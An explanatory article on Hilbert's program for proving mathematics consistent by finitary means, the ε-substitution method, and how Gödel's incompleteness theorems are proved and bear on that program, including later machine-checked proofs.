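# Hilbert's program, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the Löbian obstacle

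## What did Hilbert want to prove, and by what means?

In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) proposed a new foundation for mathematics. Mathematicians would first write out all of classical mathematics, including its reasoning about infinite sets, as a system of symbols with fixed rules. They would then prove, by reasoning so elementary that nobody could doubt it, that these rules never lead to a contradiction. Hilbert and his collaborators in Göttingen and elsewhere worked on this plan, known as Hilbert's program, for about ten years. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems showing that it could not succeed as Hilbert had conceived it. Much of modern logic grew out of the attempt and its failure. In 2013 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran into the same limits when they asked how an agent could trust the proofs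 of a successor it builds. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

### Formal theories

A *formal theory* consists of a precise language, axioms and inference rules, all so explicit that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. Hilbert (1927), in his Hamburg lecture *The Foundations of Mathematics*, described a *proof* as a surveyable array of formulas. Each formula is an axiom, comes from an earlier formula by substitution, or follows from two earlier formulas by modus ponens, the rule that yields B from "A" and "if A then B". A theory *proves* a sentence when the sentence is the last formula of a proof in that theory.

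The standard theory of the natural numbers is first-order Peano arithmetic, or PA. Hilbert's lecture includes two of its principles. One is that 0 does not come directly after any number. The other, induction, is that if 0 has a property, and a + 1 has it whenever a does, then every number has it. PA allows induction for any property that its language can express, including properties defined with the quantifiers "for all numbers" or "there is a number".

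Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, is much weaker. It has no quantifiers. It introduces functions by *primitive recursion*, which means fixing the value at 0 and a rule for getting from the value at n to the value at n + 1. Multiplication, for example, is the function f with

f(0, m) = 0
f(n + 1, m) = m + f(n, m).

The product 2 × 3 is f(2, 3), which expands to 3 + f(1, 3), then to 3 + 3 + f(0, 3), which is 6. PRA also has induction, but only for formulas without quantifiers, and we can check by calculation whether such a formula holds for any particular numbers.

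A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. Under the usual laws of logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so to show that a theory of arithmetic is consistent, it suffices to show that it does not prove 0 = 1. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement. For example, ordinary logic with the added axiom "there are exactly two objects" is consistent, since a world of two objects satisfies it, but it is unsound as a theory of the natural numbers, because there are more than two of them.

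A theory is *complete* if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. It is *decidable* if some mechanical procedure determines, for every sentence and in finitely many steps, whether the theory proves it. A finished proof can always be checked mechanically, but there may be no mechanical way to find out whether a proof exists, because a search through all possible texts never stops if there is no proof to find. Hilbert hoped for completeness and for a solution of the decision problem, the question of whether logic itself is decidable, but his first aim was to prove consistency.

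### Why consistency became urgent

Hilbert's concern with consistency began with geometry. His *Foundations of Geometry* (1899) set out axioms for points and lines. If "point" is read as a pair of real numbers and "line" as an equation, any contradiction in geometry produces a contradiction in analysis, the theory of the real numbers. Geometry is therefore consistent if analysis is. Hilbert wanted a direct proof that analysis is consistent, one that did not rely on the consistency of another theory, and he made this the second of the 23 problems he put before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in 1900.

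Soon afterwards the question became urgent. The German logician Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic, in a system where every property determines a collection of the things that have it. Bertrand Russell showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction, because the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, notes that Hilbert already knew of paradoxes in set theory but apparently saw their importance only when Russell's contradiction became public in 1902. In a 1925 lecture published as *On the infinite*, Hilbert (1926) called its effect "downright catastrophic".

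Hilbert first attempted a remedy in a 1904 talk in Heidelberg, where he argued directly that five very simple axioms for the natural numbers could not yield a contradiction. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré objected that the argument was circular because it used induction to justify induction. Hilbert still felt the need to answer this in 1927. He distinguished the induction carried out on a concrete row of signs, by building it up and taking it apart, from the induction axiom inside the formal theory, which applies to arbitrary formulas. This reply works only if the first, weaker kind of induction is enough to prove the second consistent, and the program's success depended on that mathematical question.

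In 1917 Hilbert thought that Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913) had essentially settled the consistency of arithmetic. *Principia* derived large parts of mathematics from a logical system built to avoid the paradoxes. By 1920 Hilbert had changed his mind, because the system needed an "axiom of reducibility", a postulate about which predicates exist, and he could not accept this as a law of logic.

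Meanwhile the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer was attacking classical mathematics from another side. His doctrine, intuitionism, holds that we can assert that a mathematical object exists only if we can construct it. He also rejected the unrestricted use of the *principle of excluded middle*, the law that every statement is either true or false. *The Practice of Finitism* (Zach 2001) quotes a definition from Hilbert's lectures of 1921–22 that relies on this principle. Let φ(a) be 0 if there is a number b for which a⁵ + ab³ + 7 is prime, and 1 if there is none. Then φ(2) = 0, because b = 1 gives 41. For a = 1 a search would go on forever without finding a prime, but algebra shows that φ(1) = 1, because the expression becomes b³ + 8, which always factors into (b + 2)(b² − 2b + 4). Nothing guarantees in advance that either a prime or a helpful identity will turn up for every other a. Classical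 mathematics still treats φ(a) as having a definite value, and Hilbert thought that forbidding such definitions would cripple mathematics.

Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, joined Brouwer's side and in 1921 published a paper on the "new foundational crisis" in mathematics. Hilbert answered that summer with three talks in Hamburg, which present the program in its mature form. But according to *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), a historical note from the British Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, Brouwer remarked in 1927 that without a consistency proof formalism had, by its own standards, secured nothing. He was right, and the intuitionists also doubted how much such a proof would be worth.

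### The finitary standpoint

A consistency proof can reassure a sceptic only if the sceptic accepts its methods. Hilbert's new idea in Hamburg was to restrict these methods to what he called *finitary* reasoning, which deals with concrete finite objects and makes no appeal to a completed infinity. The simplest such objects are numerals, which Hilbert wrote as rows of strokes such as 1, 11 and 111. He treated the signs "2" and "3" as mere abbreviations of 11 and 111. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that putting 11 before 111 gives the same row as putting 111 before 11, and 3 > 2 means that 111 is longer than 11. Anyone can see that this is so, and Hilbert held that all scientific thinking presupposes this kind of seeing. He did not mean that numbers are marks of ink, since it must always be possible to add one more stroke and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*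 points out, he doubted that the physical universe was infinite.

Statements of existence are finitary when they come with a bound. Hilbert's example used the largest prime number known at the time, a number p of 39 digits. Euclid's argument shows that there is a new prime between p + 1 and p! + 1 (where p! is the product of all numbers from 1 to p). This is finitary because "there is" only abbreviates a very long but finite list: p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is prime, and so on up to p! + 1. Without the upper bound, the claim is simply that there is a prime greater than p, and the list has no end. This claim is weaker, but it is not finitary if taken as a statement in its own right.

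A finitist reads a general statement, such as a + 1 = 1 + a for any numeral a, as a conditional assertion that the equation will hold of any numeral someone produces. Reading it as an infinite conjunction of equations would treat all the numerals as given at once. One can justify the statement by looking at how numerals arise, since adding a stroke to the front of a row of strokes gives the same row as adding one to the end. Its negation, however, would be that the equation fails for some numeral, which is an existence claim with no bound on the numeral. The finitist can assert the general statement but cannot meaningfully deny it, and so cannot use the principle that it either holds for every numeral or has a counterexample.

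To claim that a theory is consistent is to claim that if someone produces an array of formulas, it will not be a proof of 0 = 1. A formal proof is a finite row of signs, as concrete as a numeral, so one can check whether it obeys the rules and what its last line is. Hilbert compared proving consistency to proving that √2 is irrational, where one shows that nobody can exhibit two numerals a and b with a² = 2b². The theory may be about infinite sets, but its proofs are finite, and the consistency claim concerns only the proofs.

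According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hilbert never gave a general account of how far finitary methods extend and only offered examples. These included definition by primitive recursion and induction on concrete signs. PRA formalizes both, but whether it captures all finitary reasoning is disputed.

### Real and ideal statements

Hilbert did not want mathematicians to confine themselves to finitary statements, whose logic he found unmanageably complicated. He proposed to treat the infinitary part of mathematics as an addition like those already made in geometry and algebra. Geometers add "points at infinity" to the plane so that any two lines meet, even parallel ones, and algebraists add the square root of −1 to simplify the laws about the roots of equations. *Real* statements are those, such as 3 > 2 or 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, that a calculation can verify or refute. *Ideal* statements, such as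 those that quantify over all numbers or all sets, need not have a meaning that one could check directly. Mathematicians add them so that the ordinary laws of logic hold everywhere.

Adding ideal elements to a theory is legitimate provided that it does not change what already holds among the old objects. A consistency proof would show that this condition is met. Suppose a theory with ideal statements proved a false equation, say 2 + 2 = 5. Counting strokes shows that 2 + 2 and 5 are different numerals, and if the theory contains basic arithmetic, this count can be turned into a formal proof of 2 + 2 ≠ 5 within it. The theory would then be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, every real statement it proves is true, even if the proof uses infinite sets.

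In 1927 Hilbert extended the argument to general statements, using Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, as his example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and p, with p greater than 2, satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. Suppose a theory proves this using ideal statements, and there is a finitary proof that the theory is consistent. If someone found particular numerals that satisfied the equation, the theory would prove aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for them by copying the calculation, and aᵖ + bᵖ ≠ cᵖ by substituting them into the general theorem. The consistency proof rules this out, so no such numerals can be found. This reasoning is itself finitary, so an infinitary proof of Fermat's theorem together with a finitary consistency proof is as good as a finitary proof.

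Logicians call a larger theory *conservative* over a smaller one for a class of sentences if the smaller theory proves every sentence of that class that the larger one proves. Hilbert claimed that ideal mathematics would be conservative over finitary mathematics for finitary statements.

The argument does not carry over to unbounded claims of existence. A theory could prove that some number has a property A and also prove, for each numeral separately, that the number it denotes lacks A. The existence claim would then be false, but the theory could still be consistent. Consistency therefore guarantees that a theory's finitary consequences are true, but not that the theory is sound.

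In 1925 Weyl asked whether a consistent stock of formulas was anything more than "the bloodless ghost of analysis". Hilbert replied with an analogy to physics. A physicist tests only some consequences of a theory by experiment and does not require every intermediate formula to have an observable meaning. Likewise, only the real statements of mathematics can be verified directly. Many philosophers have concluded that Hilbert regarded infinitary mathematics as a meaningless instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia's milder reading fits the analogy better. On this reading, a successful consistency proof would show that one *could* treat the ideal statements as meaningless and lose nothing, much as one can theorize about electrons without seeing them.

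### The ε-substitution method

Hilbert's basic strategy for proving consistency is easiest to see in a theory without quantifiers, which he treated in his lectures of 1921–22. One takes a supposed proof of a false formula such as 0 ≠ 0, rearranges it into a tree, replaces the variables with numerals and calculates the value of every term, which leaves only formulas about particular numerals. An equation counts as correct if the same numeral stands on both sides, and the usual truth tables extend this definition to compound formulas. Every axiom is then correct, and modus ponens leads only from correct formulas to correct formulas. But 0 ≠ 0 is not correct, so the supposed proof cannot exist.

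Quantifiers spoil this, because no calculation settles a formula that begins with "for all numbers". Hilbert's answer was to replace quantifiers by a new kind of term. For a formula A(x), the term εₓA(x) stands for some object that has the property A, if anything has it. It obeys what Hilbert called the transfinite axiom:

A(t) → A(εₓA(x)), for any term t.

If anything has the property A, then the object that ε picks has it. "There is an x with A" therefore becomes A(εₓA(x)). "Every x has A" becomes A(εₓ¬A(x)), where ¬ means "not", because if even the best candidate for a counterexample has A, everything does. In class, Hilbert illustrated an earlier version, in which ε picked the counterexample directly, with the property of being corrupt. The chosen object was Aristides, an Athenian statesman famous for his justice, so if even he is corrupt, everyone is.

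In this formalism the infinite enters a proof only through ε-terms, and a consistency proof becomes a procedure for eliminating them. Suppose a derivation of 0 = 1 contains a single ε-term, e = εₓA(x). After the same preparation as before, every formula is numerical except for the occurrences of e. The derivation uses the transfinite axiom finitely many times, each time in the form A(t) → A(e).

Replacing e by 0 throughout turns each of these instances into A(t) → A(0), and a calculation shows whether it is true. If all of them are true, then the array derives 0 = 1 from true numerical formulas by modus ponens alone, which is impossible. If one of them is false, then A(t) is true and A(0) is false for that t, so the value n of t is a number with the property A. Replacing e by n in the original derivation turns every instance into A(t) → A(n), which is true because A(n) is true. Again 0 =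 1 would follow from true formulas, so the derivation cannot exist.

For example, let A(x) be x · x = 9, and suppose the derivation contains the instances A(2) → A(e) and A(3) → A(e). If we replace e with 0, the first is true because 2 · 2 is not 9, but the second is false because 3 · 3 = 9 and 0 · 0 is not 9. If we replace e with 3, both are true.

The method also handles induction, which is expressed here as the principle that εₓA(x) is the *smallest* number with the property A. One tries the numbers from 0 up to n and replaces εₓA(x) with the first that has the property. No step refers to all numbers, and a sceptic can follow each step with pencil and paper.

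Choosing values for ε-terms becomes difficult when one term contains another. The right value for εₓA(x, εᵧB(y)) depends on the value of the inner term, εᵧB(y). But the derivation may contain the instance B(εₓA(x, εᵧB(y))) → B(εᵧB(y)), which makes the inner term depend on the outer one. Suppose that both terms start at 0, that a first correction changes the outer term to n, and that B(n) is true while B(0) is false. Then this instance is false, and the inner term must change to n too. But the outer value was chosen to satisfy A(x, 0) and may not satisfy A(x, n), in which case the corrections begin again. If the corrections always end, the theory is consistent. The main difficulty is to prove by finitary means that they do.

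### From Ackermann's dissertation to Bologna

Wilhelm Ackermann, a student of Hilbert's, took up the general problem in his 1924 dissertation. He began with a theory that has no ε-terms but allows functions to take other functions as arguments. Even in this theory it was not obvious that every calculation stops. Ackermann attached to each term an index that shrinks with every step, and his indices behave like *ordinals*, the numbers with which the set theorist Georg Cantor had extended counting past the finite. He explained in elementary terms why the shrinking must end. Suppose each step on a pair of numbers (n, m) either lowers m, or lowers n and replaces m with any number, so that (2, 5) may pass to (2, 4) and then to (1, 1000). The second number can increase, but the first must drop within m + 1 steps, and it can drop only n times, so the pair must eventually reach (0, 0). Ackermann saw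 nothing transfinite in this, and Zach finds no record of an objection from Hilbert or his assistant Paul Bernays. The school thus accepted more as finitary in practice than its published examples suggested.

Ackermann then turned to ε-terms for numbers and, with restrictions, for functions, which he needed for analysis. When a new value conflicted with an earlier one, his procedure went back and revised the earlier one. Hilbert, in a letter recommending him for a fellowship, wrote that the proof used "exclusively primitive and finite inference methods". Flaws in the proof soon emerged, but Hilbert's circle thought they could be fixed. In 1925 John von Neumann gave a correct proof for a more limited system, without the induction axiom. Ackermann built on this to devise a new substitution procedure, which he sent to Bernays, and both believed it covered all of first-order arithmetic. According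 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epsilon Calculus* (2002), nobody in the school realized how serious the difficulty was until 1930.

That confidence shaped Hilbert's address to the 1928 International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna, *Probleme der Grundlegung der Mathematik* ("Problems of the grounding of mathematics"). He announced that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved the ε-axiom consistent for numbers, which he said disposed of the doubts about excluded middle and about induction in number theory. For analysis, he said, Ackermann had carried the proof so far that only an elementary, purely arithmetical theorem remained to be proved, stating that a certain process is finite. The claim about number theory was mistaken, as von Neumann showed with a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure shortly after Gödel's results appeared.

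Hilbert also listed open problems. One was to show that the axioms of number theory are complete, by which he meant that adding any number-theoretic formula they do not prove leads to a contradiction. He plainly expected them to be complete, for he ended by declaring that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*, no question whose answer "we shall never know". In September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, Gödel announced that they are incomplete.

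## How do Gödel's two incompleteness theorems work?

Gödel was 24 when he spoke in Königsberg and had recently finished his doctorate in Vienna. In his 1929 dissertation he had proved that the rules of first-order logic are complete, meaning that every formula true under all interpretations of its symbols has a proof. This left open whether the axioms of arithmetic settle every question about numbers.

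According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'*, Gödel then took up Hilbert's consistency problem by trying to prove analysis consistent relative to arithmetic. For this he needed a formula of arithmetic that holds of exactly the true arithmetical sentences. He soon realized that no such formula exists, for reasons close to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). But there is a formula that holds of exactly the *provable* sentences. If the provable sentences were the same as the true ones, this formula would define truth, which is impossible. So they differ, and a theory of arithmetic that proves only truths must leave some truth unproved.

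In the published proof, Gödel avoided the notion of truth and constructed a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives both results in their modern form. The first is that any consistent formal theory with a certain amount of arithmetic has a sentence in its language that it neither proves nor disproves. The second is that such a theory does not prove its own consistency. Below, T is a formal theory in the language of arithmetic that proves everything PA proves, although much of the argument also works for weaker theories.

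### Formulas as numbers

PA is a theory of numbers, so before it can prove anything about formulas and proofs, numbers have to stand in for them. Gödel gave each sign of his formal system a code. The sign 0 has the code 1, and f, which means "the successor of", has the code 3. The signs for "not", "or" and "for all" have 5, 7 and 9, and the two brackets have 11 and 13. Variables have codes from 17 upwards. To code a string of signs, one takes the prime numbers in order, raises each to the code of the corresponding sign, and multiplies the results. The numeral for two is ff0, with the codes 3, 3 and 1, so its number is

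2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 8 × 27 × 5 = 1080.

Every number has only one factorization into primes, so the symbols can be recovered from the number. Factoring 1080 gives the exponents 3, 3 and 1, which are the codes for f, f and 0, so the number stands for ff0. Gödel's system has no basic sign for equality, but if we give "=" the unused code 15, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3¹⁵ × 5¹ = 143,489,070. A proof is a list of formulas, and it is coded the same way, with the codes of the formulas as exponents. The numbers quickly become too large to write down, but they only have to exist for the argument to work.

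Operations on strings become operations on numbers. The string f0 has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Writing another f in front moves each exponent to the next prime and gives 2 the exponent 3, which turns 24 into 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080. Replacing a variable by a numeral is a longer calculation of the same kind.

Checking a proof is also a calculation on numbers. To find out whether p codes a proof of the formula with code m, one factors p, reads off its exponents, and factors each of these to recover the formulas. One then checks that every formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and that the last has the code m. The searches are all finite because everything one looks for is smaller than p. Gödel broke this procedure into a chain of 45 definitions of primitive recursive functions and relations, ending with "x is a proof of y". His 46th definition, *Bew*(x), from the German for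 "provable", differs in requiring only that *some* number codes a proof of x, and no calculation gives a limit on how far one must look for that number.

Gödel then showed that the theory T can reproduce all such calculations. For every primitive recursive relation, there is a formula that T proves for numbers that stand in the relation and whose negation T proves for numbers that do not. Let Prf(x, y) be the formula for "x codes a proof of the formula with code y", and let ⌜φ⌝ be the numeral for the code of φ. If n codes a proof of φ, then T proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝), and if n does not, then T proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝). The provability predicate □φ abbreviates "there is an x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)".

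One remaining difficulty is that the language of PA has addition and multiplication but no powers. Gödel's original system could handle sequences of numbers directly because it had variables for classes of numbers as well as for numbers. In Königsberg, von Neumann asked him whether there were undecidable sentences in number theory itself, which led Gödel to a way of coding sequences using only remainders. For example, the list 3, 1 can be recovered from the numbers 28 and 4, because dividing 28 by 4 + 1 leaves 3 and dividing it by 2 × 4 + 1 leaves 1. The Chinese remainder theorem, a result about numbers with prescribed remainders, implies that a suitable pair exists for every finite list. Addition and multiplication are enough to define remainders, and therefore Prf.

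### The diagonal lemma

The *diagonal lemma* is the step that produces self-reference. For every formula θ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ θ(⌜D⌝).

T therefore proves that D is equivalent to the statement that D's own code has the property θ. The construction of D uses a function sub, where sub(x) is the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code x and replacing its variable with the numeral for x. If "x is even" had the code 1000, then sub(1000) would be the code of "1000 is even". Computing sub(x) is a calculation on strings, so T proves the result for each x.

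1. Let E(x) be the formula θ(sub(x)), and let e be its code.
2. Let D be the sentence E(e), which is θ(sub(e)).
3. By definition, sub(e) is the code of the sentence we get by putting e into the formula with code e. That formula is E(x), so the sentence is E(e), which is D.
4. T therefore proves sub(e) = ⌜D⌝, and hence D ↔ θ(⌜D⌝).

PA has no symbol for sub, so in practice E(x) is the formula "for every y, if y is the result of substituting x into the formula with code x, then θ(y)". The construction is not circular, because D contains e, the code of a different formula, and a description of a calculation that turns e into the code of D, but not the code of D itself.

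Taking "x is not the code of a provable formula" for θ gives the *Gödel sentence* G, for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

G is the arithmetical sentence that no number stands in a certain calculable relation to one particular number. Given the coding, G is true exactly when T does not prove it.

### The first theorem

Suppose T is consistent and proves G. Then some number n codes a proof of G, so T proves Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) and therefore □G. But T also proves G → ¬□G, and hence ¬□G. This contradicts the consistency of T, so T does not prove G. G is therefore true. The liar sentence leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false, but G can be true and unprovable without contradiction.

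Showing that T does not prove ¬G requires a stronger assumption than consistency. Suppose T proves ¬G. Then T proves □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, it does not also prove G, so no number codes such a proof, and for each n separately T proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜G⌝). T would then prove that a number with a certain property exists, but also prove, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. A consistent theory can do this, as we saw with Hilbert's unbounded existence claims, because a proof has finitely many steps and cannot combine infinitely many refutations. Gödel therefore assumed that T is *ω-consistent*, meaning that it never does this for any property. Every sound theory is ω-consistent. Today logicians usually assume something weaker, *Σ₁-soundness*, which means that whenever T proves that a number with a calculable property exists, there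 is one.

In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by changing the sentence, so that the proof assumes only that T is consistent. A formula φ is *Rosser-provable* if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that is equivalent, in T, to "R is not Rosser-provable".

- If T proves R, let n code a proof. No number below n codes a proof of ¬R, since T is consistent. There are only finitely many such numbers, and T can deal with them one at a time. So T proves that R is Rosser-provable, and therefore proves ¬R, which is a contradiction.
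- If T proves ¬R, let m code a proof. No number up to m codes a proof of R, and T proves this too. T therefore proves that any proof of R has a code larger than m, so that a proof of ¬R comes before it. Hence T proves that R is not Rosser-provable, which means that it proves R, again a contradiction.

Rosser's comparison of codes bounds the search, so a claim about all numbers becomes a finite list of cases.

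The theorem needs very little arithmetic. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) starts from the theory R₀, which has no induction. Apart from the laws of equality, its axioms are the true sums and products of particular numerals, such as 2 + 3 = 5, the inequalities between different numerals, and, for each n, the statement that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1 and so on up to n − 1. If T extends R₀ and is Σ₁-sound, then for any collection of numbers that a program can list, there is a formula A(x) such that T proves A(n) for exactly the numbers n in the collection.

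Let C be the set of codes of all formulas φ(x) for which T proves ¬φ(⌜φ⌝), where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ. A program can list C by going through all proofs in T. Let A(x) be the formula for C, and let a be the code of A. T proves A(a) if and only if a is in C, and a is in C if and only if T proves ¬A(a). Since T is consistent, it proves neither A(a) nor ¬A(a).

Adding G to T as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the extended theory is still a formal theory that contains arithmetic and so has its own Gödel sentence. The theorem also follows from the fact that no algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, a connection that became clear only a few years later.

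### The second theorem

The proof that T does not prove G assumed only that T is consistent. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the second theorem rests on carrying out this proof inside T. T therefore proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do.

Gödel only sketched this argument in 1931. He promised a second paper that would extend it to other theories, but logicians soon accepted the result and he never wrote it. Hilbert and Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, with a list of conditions that the provability predicate must satisfy. In the form now usual there are three of these *derivability conditions*, for all sentences φ and ψ:

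- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a code n, and T proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation. D2 expresses the fact that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line by modus ponens gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 formalized inside T. It is the hardest to establish because T must prove, using induction, that checking any proof yields a further proof.

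Let ⊥ be the sentence 0 = 1. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, the sentence stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

1. T proves G → ¬□G, by the diagonal lemma.
2. T proves □(G → ¬□G), by D1 applied to line 1.
3. T proves □G → □¬□G, by D2 applied to line 2.
4. T proves □G → □□G, by D3.
5. T proves □¬□G → (□□G → □⊥). This holds because ¬□G → (□G → ⊥) is a law of logic, to which we apply D1 once and D2 twice.
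6. T proves □G → □⊥, by lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. T proves Con(T) → ¬□G, by reversing line 6.
8. T proves Con(T) → G, by line 7 and the diagonal lemma.

If T proved Con(T), then by line 8 it would prove G, and by the first theorem it would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

The converse of line 8 is easier. Since ⊥ implies everything, T proves □⊥ → □G, and so it proves that G implies Con(T). G is therefore equivalent in T to Con(T). Martin Löb later generalized the second incompleteness theorem using the same three conditions.

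### What the second theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the theory T has mechanically recognizable axioms, is consistent, and contains enough arithmetic to prove the derivability conditions. Saitou and Noguchi prove it for every such theory that extends IΣ₁. IΣ₁ consists of the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order, with induction only for formulas of the form "there is a number such that…" in which a calculation can check the rest. PA, which has full induction, is much stronger. T need not be sound, or even ω-consistent.

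A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency. Suppose that T is consistent, and let T′ be T with ¬Con(T) as a new axiom. T′ is also consistent, because otherwise T would prove Con(T), which the second theorem rules out. T′ proves that T is inconsistent, and any proof in T is also a proof in T′, so T′ proves ¬Con(T′). T′ also refutes its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to Con(T′), so Gödel needed to assume more than consistency to show that his original sentence is undecidable. If T is Σ₁-sound, it proves neither Con(T) nor ¬Con(T).

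The second theorem also depends on the formula that expresses consistency. If □ is replaced with Rosser's predicate, T proves "0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable". This sentence seems to express consistency as well as Con(T) does, because the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones if T is consistent. To prove it, T uses a proof of ¬(0 = 1), with some code m, and checks the numbers up to m to show that any proof of 0 = 1 would come later. This does not show that T is consistent, because it rules out only proofs of 0 = 1 that come before m. Rosser's predicate satisfies D1, so by the derivation above it must fail D2 or D3. The second theorem therefore requires that the formula pick out the right sentences and that T be able to prove that provability, as the formula defines it, behaves as D2 and D3 require.

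Other formulas for consistency are also unprovable. One, studied by the logician Robert Jeroslow, expresses that no sentence is both provable and refutable. Let J be a sentence for which T proves J ↔ "J is refutable", and assume that T proves J → □J. If T proved Jeroslow's formula, it would prove ¬J, since J implies that J is both provable and refutable. But then J would be refutable, T would prove that J is refutable, and so T would prove J as well as ¬J. This argument uses a single instance of a principle like D3 and does not use D2.

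### Machine-checked proofs

Few textbooks spell out the proofs of the derivability conditions in full. *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson, 2014) reports that George Boolos, who wrote a standard book on the logic of provability, called his own proofs "incomplete" and "irremediably messy". A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so it does not allow such gaps. Natarajan Shankar began using one to check Gödel's work in 1986. By the time Paulson began, others had checked the first theorem at least three times, but nobody had checked the second.

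Paulson formalized both theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle, following a detailed proof by the mathematician Stanisław Świerczkowski. Świerczkowski's proof replaces numbers with hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are finite sets of the same kind. An ordered pair is then a set, and there is no need for primes or remainders. The work was still laborious, and deriving the elementary properties of "is a subset of" inside the formal theory took over 200 lines. Paulson also found a significant gap in Świerczkowski's proof and closed it by a different method. His companion paper, *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson 2015), describes the full development, which takes under 12,400 lines for both theorems.

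Saitou and Noguchi wanted a proof that stays within arithmetic throughout. Russell O'Connor's earlier version of the second theorem had taken several of the necessary facts as axioms, and Paulson's was about sets. Saitou and Noguchi completed proofs of both theorems in the proof assistant Lean in September 2024 and published an account in 2026. As far as they know, nobody had done this before. To avoid writing out most of the formal derivations in IΣ₁, they show that a sentence holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms, then use the completeness theorem from Gödel's dissertation to conclude that a derivation exists.

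### How the theorems were received

In Königsberg Gödel had only the first theorem. Von Neumann, in the audience, saw at once that it mattered for Hilbert's program. Soon after the conference he wrote to Gödel that he had found a corollary, that consistency is unprovable. Gödel had already found it and published an abstract. He also announced his discovery to the Vienna Academy of Sciences in 1930, as R. B. Braithwaite notes in his introduction to the English translation, *On formally undecidable propositions of Principia Mathematica* (Gödel 1962). He submitted the full paper on 17 November, and it appeared in January 1931.

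Bernays studied it that month and wrote to Gödel on 18 January that if Gödel's formal system can express every finitary argument, as von Neumann assumed, then no finitary proof of the system's consistency is possible. He added that he, like Gödel, thought this assumption "not at all obvious".

Ackermann and Bernays believed that they already had a finitary consistency proof for number theory, using ε-substitution, and its methods seemed easy to formalize in number theory itself. By Gödel's second theorem, either the proof or this impression of its methods had to be wrong. On 10 March von Neumann found a flaw in the proof. To show that the process of correcting substitutions always ends, Ackermann needed a bound on the number of corrections that did not depend on the numerals substituted along the way. Von Neumann gave an example in which the number of corrections depends on those numerals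 as well as on how the ε-terms are nested. The termination argument therefore had a gap once the nesting was three deep.

Bernays was still puzzled after this. He wrote to Gödel on 20 April that he had repeatedly thought through Ackermann's proof and found it correct. Gödel's results implied that the proof could not be formalized in number theory, even one with only addition and multiplication, but Bernays could not see which step stood in the way. Zach relates that in 1933 Ackermann was still reporting to Hilbert that Bernays thought the result "does not seem to harmonize with the work of Gödel".

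## Did the second incompleteness theorem refute Hilbert's program?

Gödel's second theorem does not mention finitary reasoning, so applying it to Hilbert's program takes a further argument. Let T be a formal theory strong enough for the theorem to apply, such as PA. The usual argument, which Zach spells out, runs as follows.

1. Suppose someone has a finitary proof that T is consistent.
2. T contains all finitary reasoning, so T can reproduce this proof.
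3. The finitist has proved that any given x is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T. In the language of T this is the formula ¬Prf(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝), so T proves this formula with x as a variable.
4. By ordinary logic, T then proves the formula for all x, which is Con(T).
5. By the second theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if it is consistent. So there is no finitary proof that T is consistent.

If the argument works for PA, it also rules out a finitary consistency proof for analysis or set theory. These theories include arithmetic, so a proof that they are consistent would also prove that PA is consistent.

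Critics have contested step 2, which assumes that T covers every method a finitist may use, and step 3, which assumes that the usual formula expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency.

### How far finitary reasoning reaches

Gödel himself did not accept step 2 in his 1931 paper, which left open the possibility of finitary proofs that his formal system could not express. Hilbert went further in his 1934 preface to *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, the treatise that Bernays wrote for the two of them. He called it an error to think that Gödel's theorem had shown his proof theory to be unworkable. He thought it showed only that "one must exploit the finitary standpoint in a sharper way" to reach stronger consistency proofs.

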